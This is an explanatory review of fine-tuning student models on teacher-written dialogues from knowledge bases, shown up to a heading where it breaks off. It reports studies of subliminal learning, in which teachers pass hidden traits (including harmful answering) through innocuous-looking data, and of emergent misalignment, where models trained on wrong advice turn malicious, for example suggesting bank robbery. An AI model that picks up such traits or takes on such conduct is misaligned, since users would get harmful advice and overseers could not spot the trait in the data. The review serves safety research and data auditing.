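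Facts in a dialogue don't average like this, since mixing answers of 15 and 30 doesn't produce 22.5, but asking the teacher each question several times still seems to help. Cui and Pei used two models that are tiny by current standards, having GPT-2 teach the smaller DistilGPT2 to answer biomedical questions. With five teacher answers per question instead of one, the average similarity between the student's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.319 to 0.353.

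In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove a stronger result for a broader class of regression problems. A student trained to match a biased teacher can keep a constant error however much data it gets and however carefully the developer tunes it. They propose instead using the teacher to estimate the student's mistakes on examples with known answers. The developer uses those estimates to correct the student, and its error shrinks as the data grows. They tested this method on regression and image classification, not language models. It requires known answers, which a developer could take from a knowledge base if the records are correct.

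Training metrics can also fail to reveal bias. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses a simple network whose teacher cannot represent one of the factors that determine the right answer. As that factor becomes more important, the student moves further from the truth, but its distance from the teacher stays the same, and so does the training loss. Similarly, if a teacher never connects alcohol with metformin, the student could reproduce its dialogues perfectly and still give a heavy drinker unsafe advice. Another 10,000 dialogues from the same teacher would not help.

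### When students outperform their teachers

If the teacher's mistakes are random, however, the student can outperform the teacher. *Transcendence* (2024) proves this for a teacher that gives a random answer with some fixed probability and a correct one otherwise. A student that learns the teacher's probabilities will do better than the teacher if it is sampled at a low enough temperature, for the same reason that 20 different wrong limits are almost never sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

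*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the idea on a knowledge graph that kept the structure of one based on Wikidata but used fictional names, so that no model could know the facts in advance. The study simulated experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false facts, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10 million short paragraphs generated from those beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1.

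The result depends on the experts making their errors independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that real models often make the same errors, so using several teachers should still help, but much less than in the simulation. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people share misconceptions too, and describe another way for a student to outperform its teachers, in which each source writes mostly about what it knows best. A developer could imitate this by testing several teachers on each subject and giving the drug records to the one most accurate about drugs.

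Long answers make it harder to learn from a noisy teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfect teacher whose output has some probability of being disturbed by noise at each token. If that probability is 1%, about 61% of 50-token answers contain no disturbed token, but only 0.7% of 500-token answers do. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of fixed examples a student needs to match the undisturbed teacher grows exponentially with answer length. The number grows far more slowly if the noisy teacher can instead supply the next token at each point in the student's own answers. Most slips in a real dialogue are harmless changes of wording, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic for this kind of data.

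One of their guarantees also states how much noise is too much. It covers a student that doesn't know what the noise looks like and can question the teacher in this way, and it holds only if

$$\eta\,(1+\rho) < 1$$

where ρ is the largest share of the noise that falls on any single wrong token. If every error is the same, ρ is 1, and the noise has to strike less than half the time. If the errors are spread evenly over 20 wrong tokens, ρ is 0.05, and it can strike up to 95% of the time. This is the vote from the metformin example in another form.

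Training on a teacher's output can make a student better in some ways and worse in others. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared translation students trained on a teacher's output with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students hallucinated more often and reproduced more of the original training text, even though they had never seen it directly. They produced 3.4% more exact matches and showed 57% more memorisation on a second measure. But on the low-quality part of the data, they cleaned up errors more than the other models did.

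Dialogues written from a knowledge base can contain errors introduced by the teacher and errors already in the record. When a teacher garbles a fact, the mistake may well differ from one dialogue to the next, so writing several dialogues per record gives the student a good chance of learning the correct version. This doesn't correct mistakes in the record itself. CMeKG's metformin entry wrongly lists rifampicin as an ingredient, so five teachers that rewrite it faithfully will all repeat the error, and varying the wording would only help the student learn it.

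## Can the data change behaviour beyond the facts they state?

Fine-tuning can change a student's behaviour in ways that aren't visible in any sentence of the training text, even to a reviewer who could find every false statement in it. In *subliminal learning*, the student picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a favourite animal, from text about something else. In *emergent misalignment*, training on wrong answers in one subject makes the student behave badly in others. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments designed to cause them, but it is much less clear how often either occurs with ordinary dialogue data.

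### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and used a program to discard any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked the copy for its favourite animal.

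The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers also gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and asked other models to look for the hidden trait, but neither method detected it reliably.

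They also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If student and teacher start from the same weights (parameters), one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. The student and teacher both start with weights of (1, 1), and giving the teacher a trait changes its weights to (1, 2). Given the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. Training the student to output 3 raises both its weights equally, to 1.5. On the input (0, 1), which was never in the training data, the student's output rises from 1 to 1.5, halfway to the teacher's 2.

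A student that started with weights of (3, 1) would output 4 on the training input. Training would lower both weights by 0.5, so its output on (0, 1) would fall from 1 to 0.5, further from the teacher's.

The general argument is short if the loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let *d* be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training text change with the weights. The student's step is then approximately η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the learning rate, and its overlap with the direction of the teacher is

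$$d^{\top}\left(\eta\, J^{\top} J d\right) = \eta\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. But the theorem covers only one small step, so it can't predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights.

In the experiments, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

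### Faithful paraphrases

Lists of numbers are very different from dialogues about medicines. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the closest test to rewriting a knowledge base, in which the teacher paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano. The teacher's system prompt contained instructions to love a particular animal, but each request included an instruction to preserve the meaning exactly.

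The filters were stricter than those for most training data. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed words connected with the animal. GPT-5-mini rechecked samples of the accepted paraphrases for the two animals with the strongest effects and rejected only about 2%.

They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 pairs of sentences and paraphrases, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. A control student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite. In another test, the source sentences were hostile to the animal, for example calling dolphins "vicious bullies". This table shows how many percentage points more often the students named the animal than their controls did:

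| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The effect still occurred when the text was hostile, and mentioning the animal alone often did not cause it. Before training, students chose dolphins 31.8% of the time. After training on hostile sentences paraphrased by a neutral teacher, they chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

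A faithful rewrite can therefore still carry a trait from the model that wrote it, so checking dialogues against their records may not be enough. But only two of the five preferences moved strongly, and no person checked the paraphrases for faithfulness. The system prompt also told the teacher to "imbue" its answers with its love for the animal. A developer's template would not do that, so a trait in real dialogue data would usually come from the teacher's own training and might be weaker.

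### LoRA and the system prompt

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile and depends on the training method. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap and common way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *W*₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, *B* and *A* are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and α controls the size of the change. The *rank*, *r*, limits how complex the change can be. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, *B* and *A* together have only 65,536.

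Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. *Full fine-tuning*, which adjusts all the original weights, removed the effect for every animal.

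The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. A student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers. When tested without a system prompt, the same student mentioned them in only about 13%, not much above the 9% before training. This dependence on the prompt offers a finished product little protection, because a developer will normally train and run it with the same prompt.

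Feng (2026) replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. With the rate tuned for each rank, low-rank models learned the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed far more data. Every LoRA rank worked with 250,000 examples, but full fine-tuning caught up only as the data approached a million. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples was less effective than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

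So the effect depends heavily on the settings, as Nief and colleagues argue, but it can also occur without LoRA. Based on these figures, full fine-tuning on 50,000 dialogues should carry less risk than LoRA, although nobody has shown that the thresholds for lists of numbers apply to conversations.

The choice of model also matters. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a large effect in Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Each student had the same base model as its teacher. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than those for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Some preferences shifted in the opposite direction. For example, Qwen students became less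 likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The researchers don't know why the effect was so weak in Ministral.

### When the teacher comes from another company

The teacher and student usually have different base models, because developers often use one company's model as the teacher and another's as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this setup with lists of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used data closer to dialogue, a teacher's answers to 11,000 general instructions, and tested whether the teacher's skill at counting letters would transfer.

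| Study | Teacher and student | Result with different base models | Result with the same base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | OLMo and Qwen, in both directions | No clear transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers | – |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | "Cat" in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 | "Cat" in 57% to 80% of answers |
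| *Beyond Owls* | Qwen3.6 35B to Nemotron | 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for the control | Accuracy up 16.8 points |

The Llama result came from a million number sequences, far more than most dialogue datasets contain, and one training run per student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the shared properties one at a time, mostly in very small models. They trained students with many settings and counted how many had a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of the Pythia students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. One of those students still gained 61 points, so shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but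 are not necessary.

When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text, the gap between same-model and different-model pairs disappeared, and preferences transferred in 26 of 30 different-model pairs. Fine-tuning on stored dialogues is safer in this respect because it uses only the teacher's text.

Ordinary prose may also transfer more between models than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text still contained associations with those subjects, so some of the transfer may have been ordinary learning from hints. Overall, a teacher whose base model differs from the student's probably passes on little that is hidden, but its opinions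 can still appear in what it writes.

### Wrong advice and bad conduct

Emergent misalignment doesn't need a shared base model, because the content of the training data causes it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write about 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer.

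The copies that learned from wrong answers became broadly misaligned, which the researchers define as showing intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss them.

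To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A model can become more likely to give bad advice by becoming more like a bad character, but it then also behaves badly in other situations.

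### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, although the ordinary tests still found no misalignment at that level.

Most dialogue sets should have far fewer errors than that, but some don't. In Hosen's sample of the study-abroad data, 28% of the answers contained a clearly false claim. The comparison is loose, because Gemini's errors were accidental and often appeared alongside sound advice, whereas Wang and colleagues had asked for wrong answers.

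A small number of examples can change a model's behaviour if other data doesn't dilute them. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of that advice, about 300 examples, had roughly the same effect. Three hundred bad dialogues among 50,000 would be 0.6% of the data, but if a developer later updated the model with a small batch from one faulty template, they could make up the whole batch. It is therefore safest to focus extra checking on small, late batches.

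Deleting bad examples helps less than you might expect. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 6,849 bad medical answers and 6,849 ordinary chats. In other runs, Epifano changed some of the bad answers before training. The shares in the middle column follow from those counts.

| Change to the bad answers | Bad answers as a share of the data | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
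| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A tenth paraphrased, errors kept | 50% | 29.6% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 38% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers worked better than deleting half of them, even though it left a larger share of bad data. The correct answers must therefore have helped in some way beyond diluting the bad ones. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction. Paraphrasing had no clear benefit, so varying the wording of a false claim is unlikely to make it safer.

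A developer who finds a faulty batch should rewrite the answers from corrected records and keep the questions in the dataset. These results all come from data with a lot of deliberately bad advice, so they don't show that deleting a few accidental errors is pointless.

### False facts that the student doesn't believe

The bad advice in these studies was mostly dangerous, but Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that harmless falsehoods can also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Models trained on the maths answers gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time at the mildest level and over 60% at the worst. The models wrote the wrong answers they had learned, but still gave the correct answers a higher probability on multiple-choice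 questions.

The researchers then taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 recent events whose true outcomes it had already learned well. After training, they used a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to measure how strongly the true fact was still represented. Models that still represented it more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions.

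Misalignment also depended on how the training text presented the false fact. In one version, the model writing the text was told to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. In another, the model described a world in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, although it caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice.

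This is a reason to be careful with strict templates. A teacher that must repeat every record "as is" could write hundreds of dialogues listing rifampicin as an ingredient of metformin tablets, and the student would train on them even if it had already learned the correct ingredients. The rule that lets the teacher write QUERY instead would catch some of these errors. GraphGen could make the problem worse because it favours facts that the student rejects.

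Correct updates could conceivably have the same effect. A student that firmly believes the old creatinine limits for metformin might treat the current eGFR rule as false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this concern about knowledge updates in general, but in their experiments every fact that contradicted the model's beliefs was false. They also trained each model on a single fact, so the effect may be much weaker when that fact is one of thousands.

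### How solid is the evidence?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment tended to appear late in training, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task, so stopping early often avoided it. In a medical test, early stopping prevented a related problem, the spread of untruthfulness, in 67% of cases.

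Bad advice seems more likely than bad code to misalign a model. Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on bad advice, including some with only a few billion parameters. Early stopping is still worth trying, but a student model that has learned how to answer may not yet have learned the rarer facts, which are often the reason for using a knowledge base.

Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences about art and about bodily functions. Some earlier experiments with deliberately malicious data found rates no higher than these. A developer who measures a rate of 5% therefore can't assume that false facts caused it.

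Repairing a misaligned model may also be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in the insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in answer length. Epifano controlled for length, and a short round of training on corrected medical answers still reduced misalignment by 12.5 points more than training on ordinary chat did. This supports repairing a model with correct answers from the same field.

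### Testing the teacher and keeping records

Filtering can't remove a trait passed on through subliminal learning, because the trait isn't visible in the text. The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher and student with different base models. An open teacher with its own name may be fine-tuned from the same Llama or Qwen model as the student, so the developer needs to check which base model it uses.

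The developer should also test the teacher before it writes any dialogues, using the same system prompt and template as in production. A medical developer might check whether it favours particular drug makers, pushes supplements or plays down side effects. These tests have limits, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similarly strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers had acquired them.

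The tests should also look for traits other than the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that, in experiments with colours, cities and animals, another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. For example, numbers generated by a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Similarly, if a teacher favours one brand of metformin, its student might come to favour branded drugs in general.

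The main precaution against emergent misalignment is accurate data, but the developer should also ask the finished student open-ended questions outside its subject. Standard medical benchmarks won't reveal the problem. Epifano's models all scored within one percentage point of the original on them, while the judged quality of their advice varied by more than 50 points out of 100. Ideally, the developer should compare the finished student's answers with those of a control student, trained on checked answers to the same questions when looking for the effects of wrong data, or on another model's answers when looking for the teacher's traits.

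Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking *provenance*, meaning where each piece of data came from, as well as testing the teacher. They didn't test how well either works. For dialogues made from a knowledge base, a useful provenance record would contain:

| What to store with each dialogue | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The source record's ID and version | Finds every dialogue written from a record that turns out to be wrong |
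| The teacher's exact version and, if known, its base model | Shows whether teacher and student are related |
| The full prompt, including the system prompt and persona | Reveals a trait or an error that came from the instructions |
| The temperature and date | Helps to reproduce the output |
| Any model or person that later edited the text | A second model's rewording could add that model's traits |

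A program can save all this automatically when it calls the teacher, but reconstructing it later may be impossible. A developer who learns that one teacher was faulty needs the teacher's name on each dialogue to find the ones it wrote and have another model rewrite only those. Epifano cites early results from Engels and Nanda that also favour rewriting over deletion. For two of three unwanted traits in a Gemini model, replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with another teacher's answers removed the trait, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

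## Do models trained this way answer better?

Even if a developer checks every dialogue, the student may be no better than before. "Better" can mean knowing more facts, conversing better or making fewer false statements, and a student can do well on one of these but badly on another. For example, it might converse well by asking the woman with diabetes for her eGFR, but then give her the wrong limit, 15. If it answers everything with "ask your doctor", it makes almost no false statements but shows no knowledge.

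Comparing a student model with the same model before training shows the total effect of the new data, including any change in style or answer format. To find out whether the knowledge base helped, a developer needs to compare the student with a second one, trained on a similar amount of text that the same teacher wrote without the knowledge base. Few published tests include this second comparison.

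### Better conversation, weaker answers

Bao and colleagues tested DISC-MedLLM in 2023 on consultations based on 73 real cases. GPT-3.5 played the patient for three rounds, and GPT-4 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The comparison models included Baichuan-13B-Chat, a general chat model built on the same base model as DISC-MedLLM. Both models also answered medical exam questions.

| Measure | DISC-MedLLM | Baichuan-13B-Chat |
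|---|---|---|
| Asking the patient for information | 4.64 | 4.30 |
| Accuracy | 4.47 | 4.58 |
| Helpfulness | 4.66 | 4.73 |
| Language | 4.99 | 4.95 |
| Exam questions, no examples in the prompt | 37.56% | 38.66% |
| Exam questions, examples in the prompt | 39.79% | 29.91% |

DISC-MedLLM was the best of six models at asking for information and the second worst for accuracy. The exam results are hard to interpret. DISC-MedLLM led Baichuan by ten points when the prompt included examples, but mainly because the examples lowered Baichuan's score. That drop looks more like trouble with the format than a lack of medical knowledge.

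The model's skill at asking questions almost certainly came from the 420,000 rewritten consultations, because the 50,000 dialogues from the knowledge graph end after one answer. Those 50,000 dialogues were about a tenth of the training data. Bao and colleagues did not report testing a version trained without them, so their results show very little about what the knowledge graph contributed.

The choice of judge could also have inflated the scores. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the training text, and GPT-4, from the same family, may have given higher scores to the style the student learned. That makes DISC-MedLLM's narrow lead in the overall average (4.69 against 4.68 for the next model) unconvincing. The low accuracy score is harder to dismiss, because this bias would probably have raised it.

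Fully Open Meditron also found that better conversation did not always come with better knowledge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models and used Qwen3 235B as a judge to compare each one's answers with the original model's. The judge preferred the fine-tuned EuroLLM 22B in 67% of comparisons, but that model's score on MedQA, a set of exam questions, fell from 66.6% to 63.2%. The judge also preferred the fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to Google's MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons, although MedGemma scored 8.5 points higher on MedQA.

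This judge comes from a different company than the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, and the preferences mostly held when other models judged. But Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues warn that the judge is worse than clinicians at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, so winning these comparisons is evidence that a model converses better but not that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

### What raises exam scores

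Training on the Meditron data raised Apertus 70B's average score on five medical tests from 47.2% to 53.8%, and Apertus 8B's from 35.6% to 48.4%. Some of this total gain probably comes from learning how to answer. More than half of the 8B model's gain came from PubMedQA, a test about abstracts of medical papers, where its score rose from 37.6% to 75.6%. The training data included PubMedQA's training questions. On MedXpertQA, which the researchers kept out of training, the 8B model rose only from 11.7% to 13.7% and the 70B model from 12.3% to 16.9%.

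Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also retrained the 70B model without each part of the data in turn:

| Part left out | Average on five tests | Judge preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 79.6% |
| Existing public questions | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| New exam-style questions | 52.7% | 78.7% |
| Questions based on clinical guidelines | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| New patient cases | 53.7% | 75.5% |

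The existing questions mattered most. Leaving out the guideline questions, which are the closest to dialogues from a knowledge base, did no measurable harm. The score rose by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The guideline questions may still have taught the model facts that these tests don't cover.

KG-SFT tests the knowledge source more cleanly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 exam questions and varied what accompanied the answers. The scores below are averages over tests in six languages.

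| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.4% |
| Questions and answers | 33.1% |
| The same, with ChatGPT's explanations, no graph | 38.5% |
| The same, with triples from the graph instead of explanations | 38.9% |
| The same, with explanations based on the graph, unchecked | 39.7% |
| The same, with explanations based on the graph, checked for conflicts | 41.8% |

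Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning came from having explanations at all. Basing them on the graph added 1.2 points and removing sentences that conflicted with it added another 2.1, for a total of 3.3 points from the knowledge source with the teacher and questions held constant. Turning triples into prose made little difference by itself, since the raw triples scored within a point of the unchecked explanations. Chance could account for some of these gaps, since they are small and two of the six tests have fewer than 260 questions.

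The comparison with plain fine-tuning is less fair, because Chen and colleagues trained that model at a fifth of KG-SFT's learning rate. KG-SFT's lead, averaged over their published scores, also shrinks with more data, from 10.9 points with 5% of the training questions to 3.2 points with all of them. Over half of the larger lead comes from a single test, on which plain fine-tuning scored 21.8%. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 51.2% on that test, so the plain fine-tuning probably went wrong in a way that has little to do with medical facts.

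### When the score measures wording

In ProKG-Dial, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 4,800 of their dialogues and compared its replies with those in 1,600 others from the same process. Their main result is that its BLEU-1 score, which measures shared words, rose from 0.357 to 0.391, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.375. But the training and test replies had the same 30-character limit, so the fine-tuned model could have gained simply by learning to write short replies. The study-abroad advisor also came to sound more like its teacher, but its advice got worse.

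Liang and colleagues had experts rate 200 of the dialogues, which received high marks for accuracy, but no expert rated the trained model's answers. The main comparison is with models that had no training on these dialogues, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge graph or the rewriting. A further test varied how the program moved through the graph. A student trained on dialogues from random walks scored 0.305, worse than the original model, which suggests that this measure depends heavily on matching the test dialogues.

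To test GraphGen, Chen and colleagues gave six methods the same source texts and trained the same student model on each method's questions and answers. GraphGen beat the next-best method by 1.1 points in agriculture, 2.7 in medicine and 4.7 on general questions that need several steps. This comparison shows the effect of how each method selects and rewrites facts more clearly than a before-and-after test does, but the amounts of data still differed. GraphGen's medical dataset had about 36 million tokens, while the others ranged from about 5 million to 47 million.

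These scores also measure shared words, and length may have affected them. Items in the medical test averaged 518 tokens. GraphGen's training examples averaged 658, while those of four of the five rival methods averaged under 85. A student trained on short answers tends to write short answers, which limits how many words they can share with a long one. This might be why students trained on the rivals' data did worse on the medical test than the student did before training. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the rivals' data, written from one passage at a time, weakened the student's ability to connect facts across documents.

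Their broader test is less favourable to GraphGen. They added 100,000 general examples to each dataset and tested the resulting student models on 11 agricultural tasks. GraphGen's student came first or joint first on three and last on five. It came only third on the open-ended questions from which the headline agriculture test was drawn.

EmbGen shows that word overlap can be misleading. Lenin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on data from four methods, using the same number of tokens from each, and had GPT-5 judge its answers to 250 questions per collection of documents. GPT-5 counted an answer as correct if it had no factual errors and was reasonably complete. On the most varied collection, Llama without this training scored highest on METEOR, another measure of overlap, but GPT-5 judged none of its answers correct.

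The methods had equal data budgets and used the same documents, which leaves the way each one grouped and rewrote the facts as the explanation for any gain. Lenin and colleagues report that EmbGen achieved a relative improvement of 88.9% over the best rival on the varied collection with 20 million tokens. EmbGen's student answered 17 of the 250 questions correctly, and the rival's answered 9. However, they chose EmbGen's best settings by their scores on these same questions. With the default settings, EmbGen's student also answered 9 correctly.

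Their judge scored false statements separately from missing information, which most of these studies don't do. The student trained with EntiGraph, one of the rival methods, scored best on that collection for factual accuracy and worst for completeness. It made fewer mistakes partly because it left things out. A developer who wants fewer false statements should therefore count the questions the student answers as well as its errors.

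### Dialogue against monologue

A dialogue takes more work to produce than a plain question and answer, so it matters whether the format itself helps. In *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn 10,200 exam questions and 12,000 medical articles into conversations between a doctor and a patient, who reveals the details a few at a time. They then trained small models on either the original texts or the dialogues. The models trained on dialogues learned to predict only the doctor's lines. Both versions contain the same source facts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rewriting.

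Their test, MuddyMaze, gives the model a patient's background, a question and the correct answer. The model has to put the sentences of evidence that lead to the answer in order, sometimes with irrelevant sentences mixed in. This table shows the average share of sentences in exactly the right position, across three levels of difficulty and three amounts of irrelevant text:

| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
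|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.5% | 28.6% |
| Exam questions | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| The same questions as dialogues | 29.4% | 32.8% |
| Articles | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| The same articles as dialogues | 34.1% | 29.7% |

Training on dialogues worked far better than training on exam questions, but much of that gap arose because the exam questions made the models worse. A model that has learned to reply with one option may have become bad at writing out an ordered list. Training on dialogues instead of articles raised Llama's score by about four points and did not improve Qwen's. Continuous prose about a case seems to provide most of the benefit of dialogue, at least for this task.

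The test also supplies the correct answer, so it doesn't measure whether the student knows that answer. Liu and colleagues report that training on dialogues from both sources gave better scores on ordinary exam questions than training on the original texts. Encouragingly, the scores improved even though the conversion had lost some information. Thirty-two people, including medical students, compared dialogues with their sources and judged that 79% of the dialogues made from exam questions and 74% of those made from articles kept everything essential.

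### Facts that are new to the student

Teaching a model new facts can make it less reliable about facts it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted questions made from Wikidata triples by how reliably the model could answer them before training, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data.

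The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to other questions it could previously answer. This is probably because each unknown fact trains the model to state something it has no basis for, and it then does the same elsewhere. Stopping training before the model had learned the unknown facts prevented most of the harm, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to teach those facts. The most useful examples were facts that the model already knew but couldn't recall reliably.

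Later results suggest that how a developer presents new facts matters, not just their novelty. In the 2026 experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, varied training protected older facts far better than repetitive training did. But those older facts had also been taught recently, so the result doesn't show that variety would have prevented the errors Gekhman and colleagues found.

GraphGen deliberately trains on facts that the student doesn't know. After training, its student was better at telling true statements about the graph's facts from false ones, although the training data contained no such exercises. The 2024 study found that training on unknown facts damaged a model's knowledge of other facts, which this test didn't measure.

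To test for this damage, a developer can collect a few hundred questions that the student answers correctly before training, on subjects the new dialogues don't cover, and ask them again at several points during training. If the student starts getting them wrong while its score on the new facts rises, the developer has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

### Looking up the record instead

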